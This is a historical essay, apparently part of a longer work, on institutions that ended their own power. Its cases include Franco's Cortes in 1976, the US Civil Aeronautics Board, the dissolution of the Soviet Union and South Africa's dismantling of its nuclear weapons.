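On November 18, 1976, Spain's parliament, the Cortes, voted by 425 to 59, with 13 abstentions, for a law that would replace it with an elected parliament. Francisco Franco, the dictator who had ruled Spain until his death a year earlier, had created the Cortes to approve his laws. The members who backed the law were voting to end their own jobs, whereas the American officials who gave up control of satellites and Internet names kept theirs.

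Two years later, the US Congress set a closing date for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided where American airlines could fly and what they could charge. The board had already advised Congress to remove most of the board's powers.

### Who sat in Franco's Cortes

The Cortes had about 530 members, and Sánchez Navarro (1990), in *The Political Transition of the Francoist Cortes*, calls it "a parody of a Parliament". The regime's single trade union, which included both employers and workers, had 150 seats, and local government had 111. About 100 members sat on the National Council of the Movimiento, the only legal party. Heads of family and married women elected another 104. The rest included ministers, university heads and people Franco had picked himself. Voters had chosen fewer than a fifth of the members, as *Time* noted in 1976. Many of the others held their seats because of jobs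 the government could dismiss them from.

Franco's parliament became harder to manage after his death. His last prime minister, Carlos Arias Navarro, stayed in office under the new king, Juan Carlos, and tried to loosen the regime through a series of separate bills. Sánchez-Cuenca (2012), in *El cambio político en la transición española*, points out that opposition grew with each bill.

| Vote in 1976 | Against | Abstained |
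|---|---|---|
| Right of assembly, May | 4 | 25 |
| Political associations, June | 92 | 25 |
| Penal code, July | 175 | 57 |
| Law for Political Reform, November | 59 | 13 |

The penal code mattered because it made membership of a political party a crime. On June 9 the Cortes legalized political associations and began debating the code that afternoon. During the debate, members learned that a local Movimiento official had been assassinated in the Basque Country. Arias withdrew the penal code bill to avoid a defeat, so for about five weeks it was still a crime to join a party even though parties were legal.

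The penal code bill finally passed in July with 51 percent of the votes. The Law for Political Reform needed two-thirds and went much further. Sánchez-Cuenca therefore asks why so many members who had resisted modest changes accepted a law that ended the regime.

### One law and one public vote

The king obtained Arias's resignation on July 1 and replaced him with Adolfo Suárez, the minister in charge of the Movimiento. Reformers were dismayed. Earlier that year Suárez had resisted other ministers' plans because he thought they went too far, according to *Funcionarios y procuradores en Cortes ante la reforma política de 1976* (Ponce Alberca and Selma Páez, 2023). His record made him acceptable to Franco's supporters. *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman, 2020) treats Spain as a case in which a ruling group misjudged the leaders it trusted.

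Under Suárez's short law, adult citizens would elect a Congress of 350 deputies and a Senate of 207 members, and the king could appoint additional senators. The new parliament would be free to write a constitution.

The law did not formally repeal anything. The official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (1976), published it as a Fundamental Law, the same rank as the basic laws of Franco's state. Those laws could be amended by a two-thirds vote of the Cortes followed by approval in a referendum. Members who had sworn to uphold Franco's system could therefore vote for the reform and say they had kept their oath.

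The hard-liner Blas Piñar objected that no procedure could change the regime's principles, because the regime had declared them "permanent and immutable". Fernando Suárez, one of the bill's defenders, replied that the law containing this declaration was a law like any other. Another hard-liner, José María Fernández de la Vega, complained that Franco's system had been secure against its exiled enemies but not its own people.

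Torcuato Fernández-Miranda, the president of the Cortes, chose a procedure that favored the government. He treated the bill as urgent and accepted only amendments with at least ten signatures, which ruled out 64 of the 83 proposed. Members had to vote on the whole bill rather than on each article, and they had to vote by name, so a member who expected the bill to pass had to consider whether he wanted to be on public record as opposing it.

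He also chose defenders from different parts of the regime. One was Miguel Primo de Rivera, whose uncle had founded the Falange, Spain's fascist party. A few months earlier, Primo de Rivera had complained that Arias's reforms would send members of the National Council "to the gas chamber".

Ministers and senior officials spent weeks talking to members in private, and one official took responsibility for about 60 of them. Some opponents also missed the vote. More than half of the 34 absent members came from the union group, which had only 27 percent of the seats. Its leader said that ten of his colleagues were traveling to a conference in Panama. Sánchez-Cuenca thinks the government probably arranged the absences. They didn't change the result, because the bill would still have passed if all 34 had voted against it.

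### Conservatives bargain over the electoral rules

The more serious danger came from Alianza Popular, a new coalition led mainly by former Franco ministers, with about 180 sympathizers in the Cortes. Its leaders expected to win the coming election and wanted a majority voting system, which would help them against the left in the cities. On November 17 their spokesman, Cruz Martínez Esteruelas, threatened that the group would abstain unless the Cortes voted separately on its main amendments. The newspaper article *Alianza Popular amenazó al Gobierno con la abstención* (Morer, 1976) explained that an abstention had the same effect as a vote against, because the bill needed two-thirds of the members present.

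The government could not simply agree, because the opposition parties, still outside the political system, might boycott an election without proportional representation. Ministers worked out a compromise the next morning. Seats in the Congress would be proportional, but each province would be a separate constituency with a guaranteed minimum number of deputies, and parties would need a minimum share of the vote. This gave extra weight to rural provinces, where conservatives expected to do well. An intermediary quietly checked that the opposition could accept it.

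The official record of the Cortes Españolas (1976) shows that two members voted against the compromise and 57 abstained. The Cortes then passed the whole bill. In the referendum on December 15, 94 percent of voters approved it on a turnout of 77 percent. The main opposition parties had asked people to abstain because the government had not negotiated the law with them. Sánchez Navarro cautions that the government dominated the media and put pressure on voters.

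Spain's exit terms were less certain than Scotland's in 1707, because Spanish conservatives got favorable rules but still had to win their seats.

### Few of the members came back

Most of them did not. Sánchez-Cuenca found that 145 of the 531 members stood in the election of June 1977, many of them for tiny parties loyal to Franco's memory. Only 85 stood for one of the two large parties on the center and right:

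| Party | Stood | Won a seat |
|---|---|---|
| Union of the Democratic Center, led by Suárez | 31 | 27 |
| Alianza Popular | 54 | 10 |

Martínez Esteruelas, who had fought for the electoral rules, was among the losers. The 37 winners made up 7 percent of the elected parliament. Another 40 of its members had sat in earlier Cortes under Franco, which probably explains why Sánchez Navarro gives a total of about 80. The king also appointed at least ten members of the last Cortes to the Senate, including Fernández-Miranda and Primo de Rivera.

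These results are a poor guide to what members hoped for when they voted. In the autumn of 1976 the few available polls suggested a right-wing alliance would do very well, and Suárez's party did not yet exist. During the debate Dionisio Martín Sanz, a union representative who opposed the bill, said that everyone discussing the electoral system was really wondering how to get back into the chamber. His colleagues laughed and applauded.

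But ambition cannot fully explain the vote. Members' careers would have been safer under Arias's modest reforms, which many of them had resisted. Ponce Alberca and Selma Páez found that about 82 percent of the 159 members who were career public servants and could return to their old posts voted for the law, compared with 80 percent of the whole Cortes. Excluding military officers, the figure was 88 percent. Most of those who voted yes had no notable political career afterward. Having a job to return to may have made the decision easier, but the civilians in this group were also relatively young, and younger members were more likely to support the law.

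The opponents had more in common. In Sánchez-Cuenca's statistical analysis, older and longer-serving members were less likely to support the law, as were union and National Council representatives. Military officers were about 20 percentage points less likely to support it. Sánchez Navarro counts 28 officers in the Cortes, 13 of whom voted no. Local and family representatives, who were often well known at home and could hope to win elections, were more favorable.

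### Why did so many change sides?

Sánchez-Cuenca counts 190 members who had opposed at least one of Arias's reforms but accepted Suárez's law. However, his total for supporters seems to include the 34 absentees. Even if all 34 were among the 190, the other 156 voted for the law, and it would have failed without them.

He thinks that most of these members cared less about the reform's content than about being on the winning side. Anyone left in a small minority risked having no place in the new system. Each member therefore tried to guess what the others would do, and once enough of them expected the law to pass, supporting it was safer. He borrows this idea from Ivan Ermakoff's study of how the German parliament gave full powers to Hitler in 1933 and the French parliament gave them to Pétain in 1940.

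Several things made a yes vote easier to predict in November than in the summer. Members faced a single decision rather than a series of bills. The king had inherited Arias but had picked Suárez himself, so opposing Suárez meant opposing the king, and Franco had asked his followers to be loyal to the king. On September 8 Suárez had explained his plans to the army's commanders, who did not object. The leaders of Alianza Popular then gave their followers a signal by supporting the amended law.

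Expectations leave little direct evidence, so Sánchez-Cuenca tested the idea indirectly. If the switchers had only followed the majority, they should have resembled the members who supported every reform and differed from the opponents. He found roughly this pattern but calls the result inconclusive. The same pattern could appear if the switchers were used to obeying the government, a habit that Ponce Alberca and Selma Páez also consider important. They add that some lawyers had voted against the penal code bill in July because of its irregular procedure, so not every vote against it was a vote against reform.

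Pressure from outside the Cortes also mattered, but it does not explain the timing well. Strikes and demonstrations in early 1976 had made some reform hard to avoid, but they did not increase between June and the autumn. A general strike on November 12, the largest since Franco's death, failed to paralyze the country. The political scientist Josep Colomer argues that Suárez could threaten to join the opposition if the hard-liners blocked him. Sánchez-Cuenca finds no record of such a threat and doubts that anyone would have believed it.

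The members could have defeated the law that day, but they probably could not have preserved the Cortes for long. Its term had already expired and been extended, and Fernández-Miranda had publicly mentioned that the extension could end. Officials had also studied ways to get around a no vote, including dissolving the Cortes. Federico Silva, a leader of Alianza Popular who voted yes, later wrote that the Cortes had no power to save the regime once the generals had heard Suárez out.

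### Upper chambers filled with abolitionists

Suárez had to persuade a parliament he had not chosen. Abolition was easier for the governments of Queensland and New Zealand because they appointed the members of their upper chambers, and they chose people who would vote to abolish those chambers.

The Labor Party won power in the Australian state of Queensland in 1915, but the Legislative Council, whose members sat for life, blocked or heavily amended its bills. Labor tried to abolish the Council by legislation and then by a referendum in 1917, but voters rejected abolition. The government then began appointing its own supporters to the Council. The first 13, appointed in 1917, signed a pledge to support abolition, and the government had appointed another 17 by 1920. According to Queensland Parliament, the 1920 appointments gave abolition its first real chance of success.

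Edward Theodore, premier by then, also had officials check that nothing stood in the way of royal assent. Queensland Parliament's *Abolition of the Legislative Council* dates his bill to October 24, 1921, and both houses had passed it by November 3, according to Founding Docs' *Constitution Act Amendment Act 1922 (Qld)*. The terms for departing members were modest. Under Queensland Parliament's *Abolition of Legislative Council* (1922), the government could let them keep their free rail passes and use of the parliamentary library.

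New Zealand's Legislative Council was weaker and had few defenders. It grew from 13 appointed members in 1853 to a peak of 54, according to New Zealand Parliament's *Legislative Council* (2016). By the 1940s many people considered it useless because it rarely challenged the elected house. In 1950 the prime minister, Sidney Holland, appointed new members, nicknamed the "suicide squad", to vote for its abolition. It met for the last time on December 1 and closed at the start of 1951.

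Both chambers formally abolished themselves, as the Cortes did, but many of the deciding votes came from people who had accepted their seats in order to give them up. These cases are therefore poor evidence that established members will consent to lose power. Queensland's voters had also rejected abolition four years earlier, whereas Spain's law needed voters' approval to take effect.

### A regulator that kept airlines from competing

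Congress had created the forerunner of the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1938, when airlines were small and fragile. An airline needed the board's permission to start or drop a route between states, and the board controlled fares. Over the next forty years it let no new company join the large airlines that flew the main routes. Since these airlines could not compete freely on price, they competed with better meals and more frequent flights, and often flew with almost half their seats empty.

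The board had no authority over airlines that stayed within one state, so their fares could be compared with the fares it regulated. Pacific Southwest Airlines had flown within California since 1949, and its fares between Los Angeles and San Francisco were roughly half those for flights of similar length elsewhere. Michael Levine pointed this out in a 1965 article in the *Yale Law Journal*.

The large airlines replied that California was a special case, with good weather and unusually busy routes. That argument weakened after 1971, when Southwest Airlines began flying between Dallas, Houston and San Antonio at similarly low fares. Texas had different weather and traffic, but Southwest, like the California airlines, was outside the board's control. Neither state was a controlled experiment, and low fares on busy routes did not show what would happen to small towns. Still, the large airlines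 could no longer plausibly claim that competition would make ordinary commercial service impossible.

In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings that publicized these price differences. The same year, a group of the board's own staff recommended that it lose most of its control over routes and fares within a few years. In 1976 the board's chairman, John Robson, told Congress that the board supported changing the law.

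### Alfred Kahn loosens the rules from inside

President Jimmy Carter made the economist Alfred Kahn the board's chairman in June 1977. Kahn had spent much of his career studying regulated industries and thought airlines should compete. Under Robson, the board had already begun to approve large discounts. Kahn went further by allowing fare cuts more or less automatically and letting several airlines onto the same route without requiring any of them to fly it.

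These changes weakened the case against a new law. Airlines had predicted that competition would ruin them, but in 1978 cheaper tickets attracted many more passengers and the industry made record profits. A growing economy also helped, so one good year did not prove that full competition would be profitable.

Kahn's policy also made the existing system less attractive to airlines that had wanted to keep it, because the board no longer protected them reliably but they still needed its permission for many decisions. United, the largest domestic airline, had supported deregulation, unlike most of the others. By 1978 several opponents preferred a clear law to waiting to see what the board did next.

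Kahn could not make the change permanent on his own. A court might have ruled that he was stretching a law meant to restrict competition, and a later chairman could have reversed his decisions. Only Congress could credibly assure airlines that the old controls would not return.

It did so in the Airline Deregulation Act, which Carter signed on October 24, 1978. The act removed the board's powers in stages:

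- Its control over domestic routes ended on December 31, 1981.
- Its control over domestic fares ended on January 1, 1983.
- The board itself closed at the end of 1984.

In the interval, a recession, high fuel prices and a strike by air traffic controllers hurt many airlines, and Braniff, a large carrier, went bankrupt in 1982. Some people blamed deregulation. But as with the Internet contract in 2016, the closure would go ahead unless Congress acted, and Congress left the dates unchanged.

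### How far did the board choose its end?

Congress made the formal decision, and the board could not have abolished itself. But the board's staff recommended that it lose its main powers, its leaders argued for this, and Kahn showed, before Congress had to vote, that the industry could survive some competition. In *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk treat the regulators' actions as an important reason reform succeeded against the wishes of powerful companies.

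The board's leaders, however, were unusual incumbents. Presidents Ford and Carter wanted less regulation and chose chairmen who agreed. This was similar to what happened in Queensland but milder, because the new members signed no pledges and still had to persuade Congress. Like Stimson in 1945, Kahn had little to lose. He had built his reputation as an economist, not as head of the board, and he left for another government post the month the act became law. Career staff had more at stake, but they had six years' notice to find other work, and some moved to other agencies.

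The Department of Transportation took over the board's remaining work on international routes, consumer protection and the review of airline mergers, and the Postal Service took over its role in setting rates for carrying mail. The Federal Aviation Administration already regulated safety, so that work did not have to move.

The board's closure went further than most of the endings Lewis studied, in that no one inherited its power to decide which airline could fly between two American cities or what it could charge. Airlines and their customers now made those decisions.

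Congress protected some of the people deregulation could hurt better than others. It guaranteed air service to small towns for ten years, with subsidies where necessary, and kept renewing the program long after the board closed. The act also promised help to experienced airline workers who lost their jobs because of deregulation. They received some preference in hiring, but Congress never funded the payments. As in Scotland, groups that kept political influence did better than those that relied on a promise.

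### A charity that outlived its disease

President Franklin Roosevelt, who had been paralyzed by what doctors diagnosed as polio, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938. It later became known as the March of Dimes, after its appeals for small donations. The foundation paid for patients' care and funded Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine, which proved effective in a large trial and came into use in 1955. Polio cases in the United States fell from nearly 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957.

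The foundation had largely achieved what people gave it money to do. It also had a national staff, thousands of local chapters and an unusually effective way of raising funds. In 1958 it announced a wider mission that included birth defects, which became its main concern. It later campaigned for newborn screening and against premature birth.

The sociologist David Sills studied its volunteers before the change and expected them to take up another cause. In *The Volunteers* (1957), he found that many valued the work and the organization itself, as well as the fight against polio. Sociologists call this kind of change of mission "goal succession".

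The foundation's survival was not necessarily a failure. Closing it would have scattered volunteers and skills that were useful against other diseases, and donors who disliked the new cause could stop giving. Its leaders also had nothing like an airline regulator's power over others. But they decided for themselves whether the work was finished, and they had enough income to carry on. Congress, by contrast, could close the Civil Aeronautics Board whatever the board's staff wanted, and the International Refugee Organization had been just as dependent on governments.

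### The mixed record of sunset laws

Some American reformers wanted to make every agency justify its survival. The political scientist Theodore Lowi proposed in 1969 that the laws creating agencies should expire after five to ten years. Colorado passed the first general state sunset law in 1976, and about 35 other states followed within a few years. These laws typically set a date on which an agency would close unless the legislature reviewed and renewed it.

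The laws ended fewer agencies than their supporters had hoped. Many of those that closed were small licensing boards or bodies that did very little, and some states found that the reviews cost more than the closures saved. People who worked for an agency or depended on it had much more reason to attend the hearings than most taxpayers did. By the early 1990s about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws.

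Texas has taken its 1977 law more seriously than most states have. A permanent commission with its own staff reviews each agency, usually every twelve years. Since the law passed, the state has abolished roughly 40 agencies and merged or transferred the work of about 50 more, but it has renewed most of those it reviewed. Renewal often came with new rules or board members, so counting only closures understates what the reviews achieved.

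A closing date had more effect at the Civil Aeronautics Board because Congress had already decided that the board's main work should stop. The state laws set dates before anyone had made such a decision, and legislators often found they still wanted the work done. They could also use the deadline to bargain over something else. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing the board that licenses the state's doctors, because a dispute over other legislation had held up the necessary bill. The governor had to call a special session to keep the board open.

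## The end of the Soviet Union and the weapons it left behind, 1985 to 1996

The Soviet Union broke up within about four months of a failed coup, whereas the Civil Aeronautics Board had six years' notice that it would close. Few of the people who ran the Union's central institutions wanted it to end, but they barely used their army of around four million to hold it together. Some of the Union's nuclear weapons were in Ukraine, which gave up the last of them in 1996. By then South Africa had dismantled its own small nuclear arsenal.

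### The party gives up its monopoly

Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Communist Party in March 1985. The party controlled the government, the army and nearly all of the economy, and no opposition was strong enough to make it share power. Gorbachev wanted the system to work better, and his economic program, perestroika ("restructuring"), gave factory managers more say over production and wages. Under glasnost ("openness"), newspapers could criticize officials, which Gorbachev hoped would pressure those who obstructed him.

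In 1988 Gorbachev persuaded the party to accept a new parliament, the Congress of People's Deputies, with contested elections for many of its 2,250 seats. Several dozen senior party officials lost in March 1989, including some who ran unopposed.

Article 6 of the constitution still made the party the "leading and guiding force" of society. In December 1989 the Congress voted 1,139 to 839 against debating it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Soviet Parliament Rejects Reform Efforts* (1989). By then most of Eastern Europe's communist governments had fallen, and in February 1990 a huge crowd marched through Moscow to demand reform. The party's Central Committee agreed that month to give up the party's monopoly on power, and in March the Congress removed it from the constitution. The same session created the post of president and elected Gorbachev to it. Gorbachev gave up the party's guarantee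 of power but gained an office that party officials could not easily take from him.

### A referendum that also helped Yeltsin

The Soviet Union consisted of 15 republics, each with its own government and, on paper, the right to leave. In 1990 they elected new parliaments. Lithuania's parliament declared independence in March. In June, Russia's parliament, led by Boris Yeltsin, declared that Russian laws took precedence over Soviet ones.

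On March 17, 1991, Gorbachev asked voters whether they wanted to preserve the Union as a "renewed federation" of equal sovereign republics. About 76 percent of those who voted said yes, but the governments of Armenia, Estonia, Georgia, Latvia, Lithuania and Moldova boycotted the referendum. The Supreme Soviet declared the result "final and binding" across the whole country anyway (Supreme Council of the USSR, 1991). The US Helsinki Commission, which monitored human rights in the Soviet bloc, thought Gorbachev wanted a mandate to pressure the republics' newly elected parliaments.

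The voters had committed themselves to very little, because the question left open how much power the center would keep. Ukraine added a second question, and about 80 percent of voters there wanted to join a union only on the terms of Ukraine's declaration of sovereignty. Russia's voters also approved the direct election of a president, and in June they elected Yeltsin. Gorbachev, whom only the Congress had elected, now had a rival with a popular mandate.

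### The coup and the officers who ignored it

Gorbachev negotiated a treaty that would move many of the central government's powers to the republics, and he planned to sign it with the first of them on August 20. On August 19 a group of senior officials, most of whom he had appointed, declared a state of emergency. The group included the vice president, the prime minister, the defense minister and the head of the KGB, the security police. They held Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea.

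The plotters sent tanks into Moscow but failed to arrest Yeltsin, who climbed onto one of the tanks and called for resistance. Three protesters died before the coup collapsed on August 21. Some of the plotters' orders had little effect. General Viktor Novozhilov, who commanded the army in the Far East, said he had ignored instructions to close news organizations and deploy troops, according to RFE/RL's *Daily Report No. 169* (1991), a bulletin from an American-funded broadcaster. He also said that half the military personnel in his region had favored the coup. In the next day's *Daily Report No. 170* (1991), a KGB officer said that many of his colleagues had sabotaged their superiors' orders. Both men spoke after the coup had failed, when it was useful to have resisted, but no unit had in fact attacked the building where Yeltsin was.

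Gorbachev returned to Moscow and resigned as party leader. The Supreme Soviet suspended the party's activities, and Ukraine and several other republics declared independence within days.

### A parliament that would not dissolve itself

Gorbachev and the leaders of ten republics then proposed to replace the central institutions with an interim government. They asked the Soviet parliament "to eliminate itself", as The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets Toss Out Structures of Central State* put it. The plan needed two-thirds of the votes, and conservatives said they had enough to block it. Gorbachev hinted that he might close the Congress himself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Angry Soviet Rightists Seek to Defeat Power-Sharing Plan* (1991).

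On September 5 the Congress approved the interim arrangements by 1,682 votes to 43, with 63 abstentions. The RFE/RL bulletins show that it refused to dissolve itself. Deputies rejected the one clause that would have stopped their regular sessions, and they kept their status and privileges. Histories often say instead that the Congress dissolved itself that day, including one by the National Security Archive (2021), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents.

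The members of the Congress of People's Deputies declined to end it, but they gave a reorganized Supreme Soviet the power to amend the constitution, which only the Congress had held before. After that nobody needed to convene the Congress, and it never met officially again.

### Three republics end the Union

For a few weeks a looser union still seemed possible. At a meeting of the republics' leaders on October 11, Yeltsin and Leonid Kravchuk, Ukraine's leader, both said they would sign a new treaty, but the detailed agreements were not ready. According to Gorbachev's memoirs, Yeltsin's adviser Gennady Burbulis had by then given Yeltsin a secret memorandum recommending that Russia reform its economy without the other republics and become the Soviet Union's only legal heir. Gorbachev was hardly a neutral witness, but Yeltsin soon acted much as the memorandum advised. On October 28 he asked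 the Russian parliament for emergency powers to free prices, and announced deep cuts in funding for the Union's ministries, including 90 percent of the foreign ministry's budget.

On December 1, 92 percent of Ukrainian voters supported independence, on a turnout of 84 percent. They elected Kravchuk president the same day, and he refused to join further talks on a union treaty.

A week later he met Yeltsin and Stanislav Shushkevich, the leader of Belarus, at a hunting lodge in the Belovezha forest. On December 8 they signed an agreement declaring that the Soviet Union no longer existed and creating the Commonwealth of Independent States, a loose association with no power over its members. Yeltsin telephoned President George H. W. Bush before anyone had told Gorbachev. In the transcript of the call, published by the National Security Archive, Yeltsin described the agreement as a way to free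 the republics from a center that had given orders for over 70 years. The Russian parliament ratified the agreement by 188 votes to 6. On December 21 eight more republics joined the Commonwealth at a meeting in Alma-Ata, the capital of Kazakhstan.

Gorbachev resigned on December 25. He received a pension, a country house, bodyguards and a building for his foundation, which was little compensation for losing the presidency of a superpower. The next day one chamber of the Supreme Soviet met for the last time. Deseret News' *Soviet Legislature Dissolves Itself* (1991) reports that about three dozen people came, far too few for a quorum. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Legislators Join in Scrapping Kremlin Power*, they approved the Commonwealth by a show of hands, though the republics had already decided the matter.

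### How much did the economy matter?

Zubok's *Collapse* (2021) gives economic troubles more weight than most earlier histories do. The Soviet economy had been slowing since the 1960s, but it was still growing when Gorbachev took over, and there is little sign that it was about to collapse. The serious crisis came later. Oil prices fell sharply in 1986, and a campaign against alcohol cost the state a large part of its tax revenue. Managers used their new freedom to raise wages, while the government kept most prices fixed and printed money to cover its deficit, so people had more rubles but fewer goods to buy.

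In 1991 the republics also began to keep taxes they owed to the center. This was a political choice, so the Union's bankruptcy partly resulted from the struggle between Gorbachev and the republics' leaders, as well as contributing to it.

Poverty alone does not usually end a state. In the 1990s Cuba lost about a third of its output and North Korea suffered a famine, but both governments survived. According to *Death of the Soviet Union*, a bne IntelliNews review of Zubok's book, he considers American superiority in the Cold War, glasnost, economic failure, national movements and resistance from Soviet elites, and concludes that none of these alone could have destroyed the country.

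### Reforms that weakened the party

The historian Stephen Kotkin argues in *Armageddon Averted* (2001) that Gorbachev's reforms undid the system they were meant to save. On paper, each republic had a government, a parliament and borders. The republics obeyed Moscow because the Communist Party controlled appointments in all of them. In 1988 Gorbachev broke up much of the party's central staff, partly because he feared that conservatives there would remove him, as their predecessors had removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. This protected his position but weakened the organization that held the republics together.

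Gorbachev chose a series of reforms, each of which he thought he could control, but he did not choose to give up the Union. Treisman includes him among the leaders who lost power through their own mistakes. Zubok similarly thinks the country might have survived if it had opened up more slowly, according to *The Fall*, a review in Persuasion. The review points to China as a communist state that adopted markets and kept its political system.

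Kotkin's argument explains well why the center was so weak by 1991. But a weak center could have survived at the head of a loose federation, and most of the republics' leaders still said in October that year that they wanted one.

### Leaders who gained from the breakup

Ending the Union let Yeltsin remove Gorbachev without an election. Russia took over the Kremlin, the Soviet embassies and the permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Kravchuk, once head of ideology for Ukraine's Communist Party, became president of an independent country. Many party bosses stayed in power by adopting the nationalism of the movements that had opposed them.

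These gains explain Yeltsin's behavior better than they explain the behavior of Central Asia's leaders. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan wanted to keep a union and declined to go to Belovezha. Yet he governed independent Kazakhstan until 2019, and Islam Karimov governed Uzbekistan until he died in 2016. Both benefited greatly from a breakup they had not sought, so the fact that a leader benefited is weak evidence that he wanted it.

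Plokhy (2014), in *The Last Empire*, treats Ukraine as central to the end of the Soviet Union. Yeltsin could imagine a union that Russia led together with Ukraine. Without Ukraine, Russia would have had to subsidize the Central Asian republics and might have been outvoted by them. Yeltsin told Bush this the day before Ukraine's referendum. On this account, Ukrainian voters influenced the timing of the collapse more than Yeltsin's ambition did, although his ambition had already deprived the central government of money.

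The United States did not push for the breakup. Bush's defense secretary, Dick Cheney, wanted to encourage it, but Bush and his secretary of state, James Baker, feared a civil war like Yugoslavia's in a country with nuclear weapons. In late October Bush told Gorbachev, "we support the center". The National Security Archive calls this the core of American policy throughout 1991.

### A bank run on the state

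Lower-level officials also had something to gain. Solnick's *Stealing the State* compares their behavior to a bank run. Nobody clearly owned a Soviet factory or youth club. Officials managed these assets but did not take them, because they expected their superiors to punish anyone who did. Gorbachev's reforms gave officials more freedom and made them harder to supervise. Once some began to take assets without being punished, the others had reason to hurry, like depositors who see a line outside their bank.

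One of Solnick's examples is the Komsomol, the party's youth league. From 1987 its officials could run businesses, and some used the league's money and buildings to start banks and trading companies. Its leaders in effect disbanded it two weeks after the coup. Another example is the military draft. In November 1991 the defense minister complained to Gorbachev and the republics' leaders that several republics were refusing to supply recruits.

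This theory helps to explain why so few officials defended the Union, but not why it ended in December 1991 rather than a year later. Much of the property changed hands after the Union ended. By the summer of 1993, managers and workers held majority stakes in two-thirds of the Russian firms being privatized. Many officials also had no property to take. When the party's Central Committee closed, its staff were paid until September 23 and did not know whether they would qualify for unemployment benefits. RFE/RL reported that one private company hoped to hire former party officials to make ornamental metal plaques.

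The reforms and the bank run seem to explain why the center was weak, and the choices of Yeltsin, Kravchuk and Ukraine's voters seem to explain how the Soviet Union ended. The economic crisis made both worse. None of this required Gorbachev's consent, and he gave it only when he had nothing left to govern.

### Why was there so little fighting?

Kotkin thinks the greatest surprise is that the Soviet elite, with its enormous army and police, did not fight to save itself. One reason was Gorbachev's reluctance to use force. In 1989 he let Eastern Europe's communist governments fall without sending troops to save them. At home, soldiers killed about 20 people in Tbilisi in 1989, more than 100 in Baku in January 1990 and 14 in Vilnius in January 1991, but he never followed these killings with a general crackdown. Army officers had also seen politicians blame them for the deaths in Tbilisi and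 Vilnius, and by August 1991 many were unwilling to act without clear authority.

By December Gorbachev had little power left. He appealed to senior officers on December 10. Yeltsin, whose government could pay them, spoke to them the next day and got a better reception. The republics' leaders had also agreed to accept the existing borders between them, which removed an obvious cause of war between Russia and Ukraine for the time being.

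The breakup was not peaceful everywhere. Armenia and Azerbaijan were already fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, and a civil war in Tajikistan killed tens of thousands. Yeltsin had accepted the end of the Soviet Union, which Gorbachev led, and let 14 republics go. But in December 1994 he sent the army into Chechnya, which had declared independence from Russia, the state he led himself.

### Two parliaments that did vote to end their states

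East Germany and Czechoslovakia came to an end in the same period, but through formal votes in parliaments that could have refused.

| | Soviet Union | East Germany | Czechoslovakia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the main decision? | The leaders of three republics | A parliament elected in March 1990 | The Czech and Slovak prime ministers |
| How did the central parliament vote? | By a show of hands without a quorum, after the event | By 294 to 62, with 7 abstentions, on August 23, 1990 | By just over the required three-fifths, on November 25, 1992 |
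| What had voters chosen? | A renewed union in March 1991, then independence in Ukraine | Mostly parties that promised unification | Parties that disagreed about the federation |
| What replaced the state? | 15 independent countries | The Federal Republic of Germany, from October 3, 1990 | Two independent countries, from January 1, 1993 |

East Germany's communist rulers had lost control in the autumn of 1989, when mass protests began and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. The parliament that joined the country to West Germany was the first one East Germans had freely elected, and most of the former communists in it voted against unification. As in Queensland, many members had entered parliament to end it, but here voters had elected them. West Germany also offered good terms. East Germans could exchange wages and a limited amount of savings for West German marks at one to one, and 144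 members of their parliament received seats in the West German one until new elections in December. West Germany also paid for much of the Soviet army's withdrawal.

Czechoslovakia is closer to the Soviet case. After elections in June 1992, the Czech prime minister, Václav Klaus, wanted fast market reforms and a strong federation, while the Slovak prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, wanted a much looser one. They agreed to split the country. Polls suggested that most people in both republics opposed the split, and the governments held no referendum.

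The federal parliament was harder to persuade than either leader. A first attempt to pass the law failed on November 18. The law needed a three-fifths majority in each of three groups of deputies, and a week later it cleared those thresholds by three votes in total. The law provided for federal deputies to join the legislatures of the new states. The Czech constitution allowed for a temporary senate that could have seated them, but the Czech parliament never set one up. Klaus and Mečiar went on to govern independent countries. The federal deputies had voted to end their own jobs and had no way to enforce the promise of new seats.

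### South Africa takes apart its own bombs

South Africa's government had built six nuclear weapons in secret and was working on a seventh. Each used enriched uranium and was probably about as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Stumpf (1995), who led the committee that supervised the dismantling, puts the cost of the whole program at about $200 million over ten years.

The government had planned to use the weapons mainly for diplomacy. In the first stage of a strategy it approved in 1978, it would neither confirm nor deny that it had them. If Soviet-backed forces threatened South African territory, it would secretly tell the United States or another power, hoping they would intervene. If that failed, it might announce the weapons or test one underground. The government never went beyond the first stage.

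F. W. de Klerk became president of South Africa in September 1989 and quickly asked for a plan to dismantle the country's nuclear weapons. On February 26, 1990, he ordered the dismantling in writing. Technicians began on the first bomb in July and had essentially finished the job a year later. On July 10, 1991, South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars all but five countries from having nuclear weapons.

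In March 1993, de Klerk told parliament that South Africa's nuclear weapons had become "an obstacle" to better foreign relations (*Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*, 1993). Cuba had agreed to withdraw 50,000 troops from Angola, the Cold War was over, and joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty would make it easier to trade in nuclear technology. Some critics suspect that white leaders gave up the bombs to keep a black-majority government from inheriting them. The plant that enriched the uranium closed on February 1, 1990, the day before de Klerk legalized the African National Congress. This timing is consistent with both explanations.

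The government was less open than de Klerk's speech implied. It dismantled the weapons in secret and at first hoped never to admit that they had existed, according to South African History Online. The CIA's *South Africa* (1993), written the day after the speech, describes the announcement as an attempt to end foreign and domestic scrutiny.

Secrecy also made the work harder to verify. By the time international inspectors arrived in November 1991, the bombs no longer existed. The inspectors had to reconstruct some 20 years of uranium production from plant records and more than 270 cylinders of waste. The waste contained more uranium-235 than the bombs had. The inspectors needed 21 months, although South Africa let them visit almost anywhere. In 1946 the United States had feared that it would be unable to tell whether a much less cooperative country was hiding uranium.

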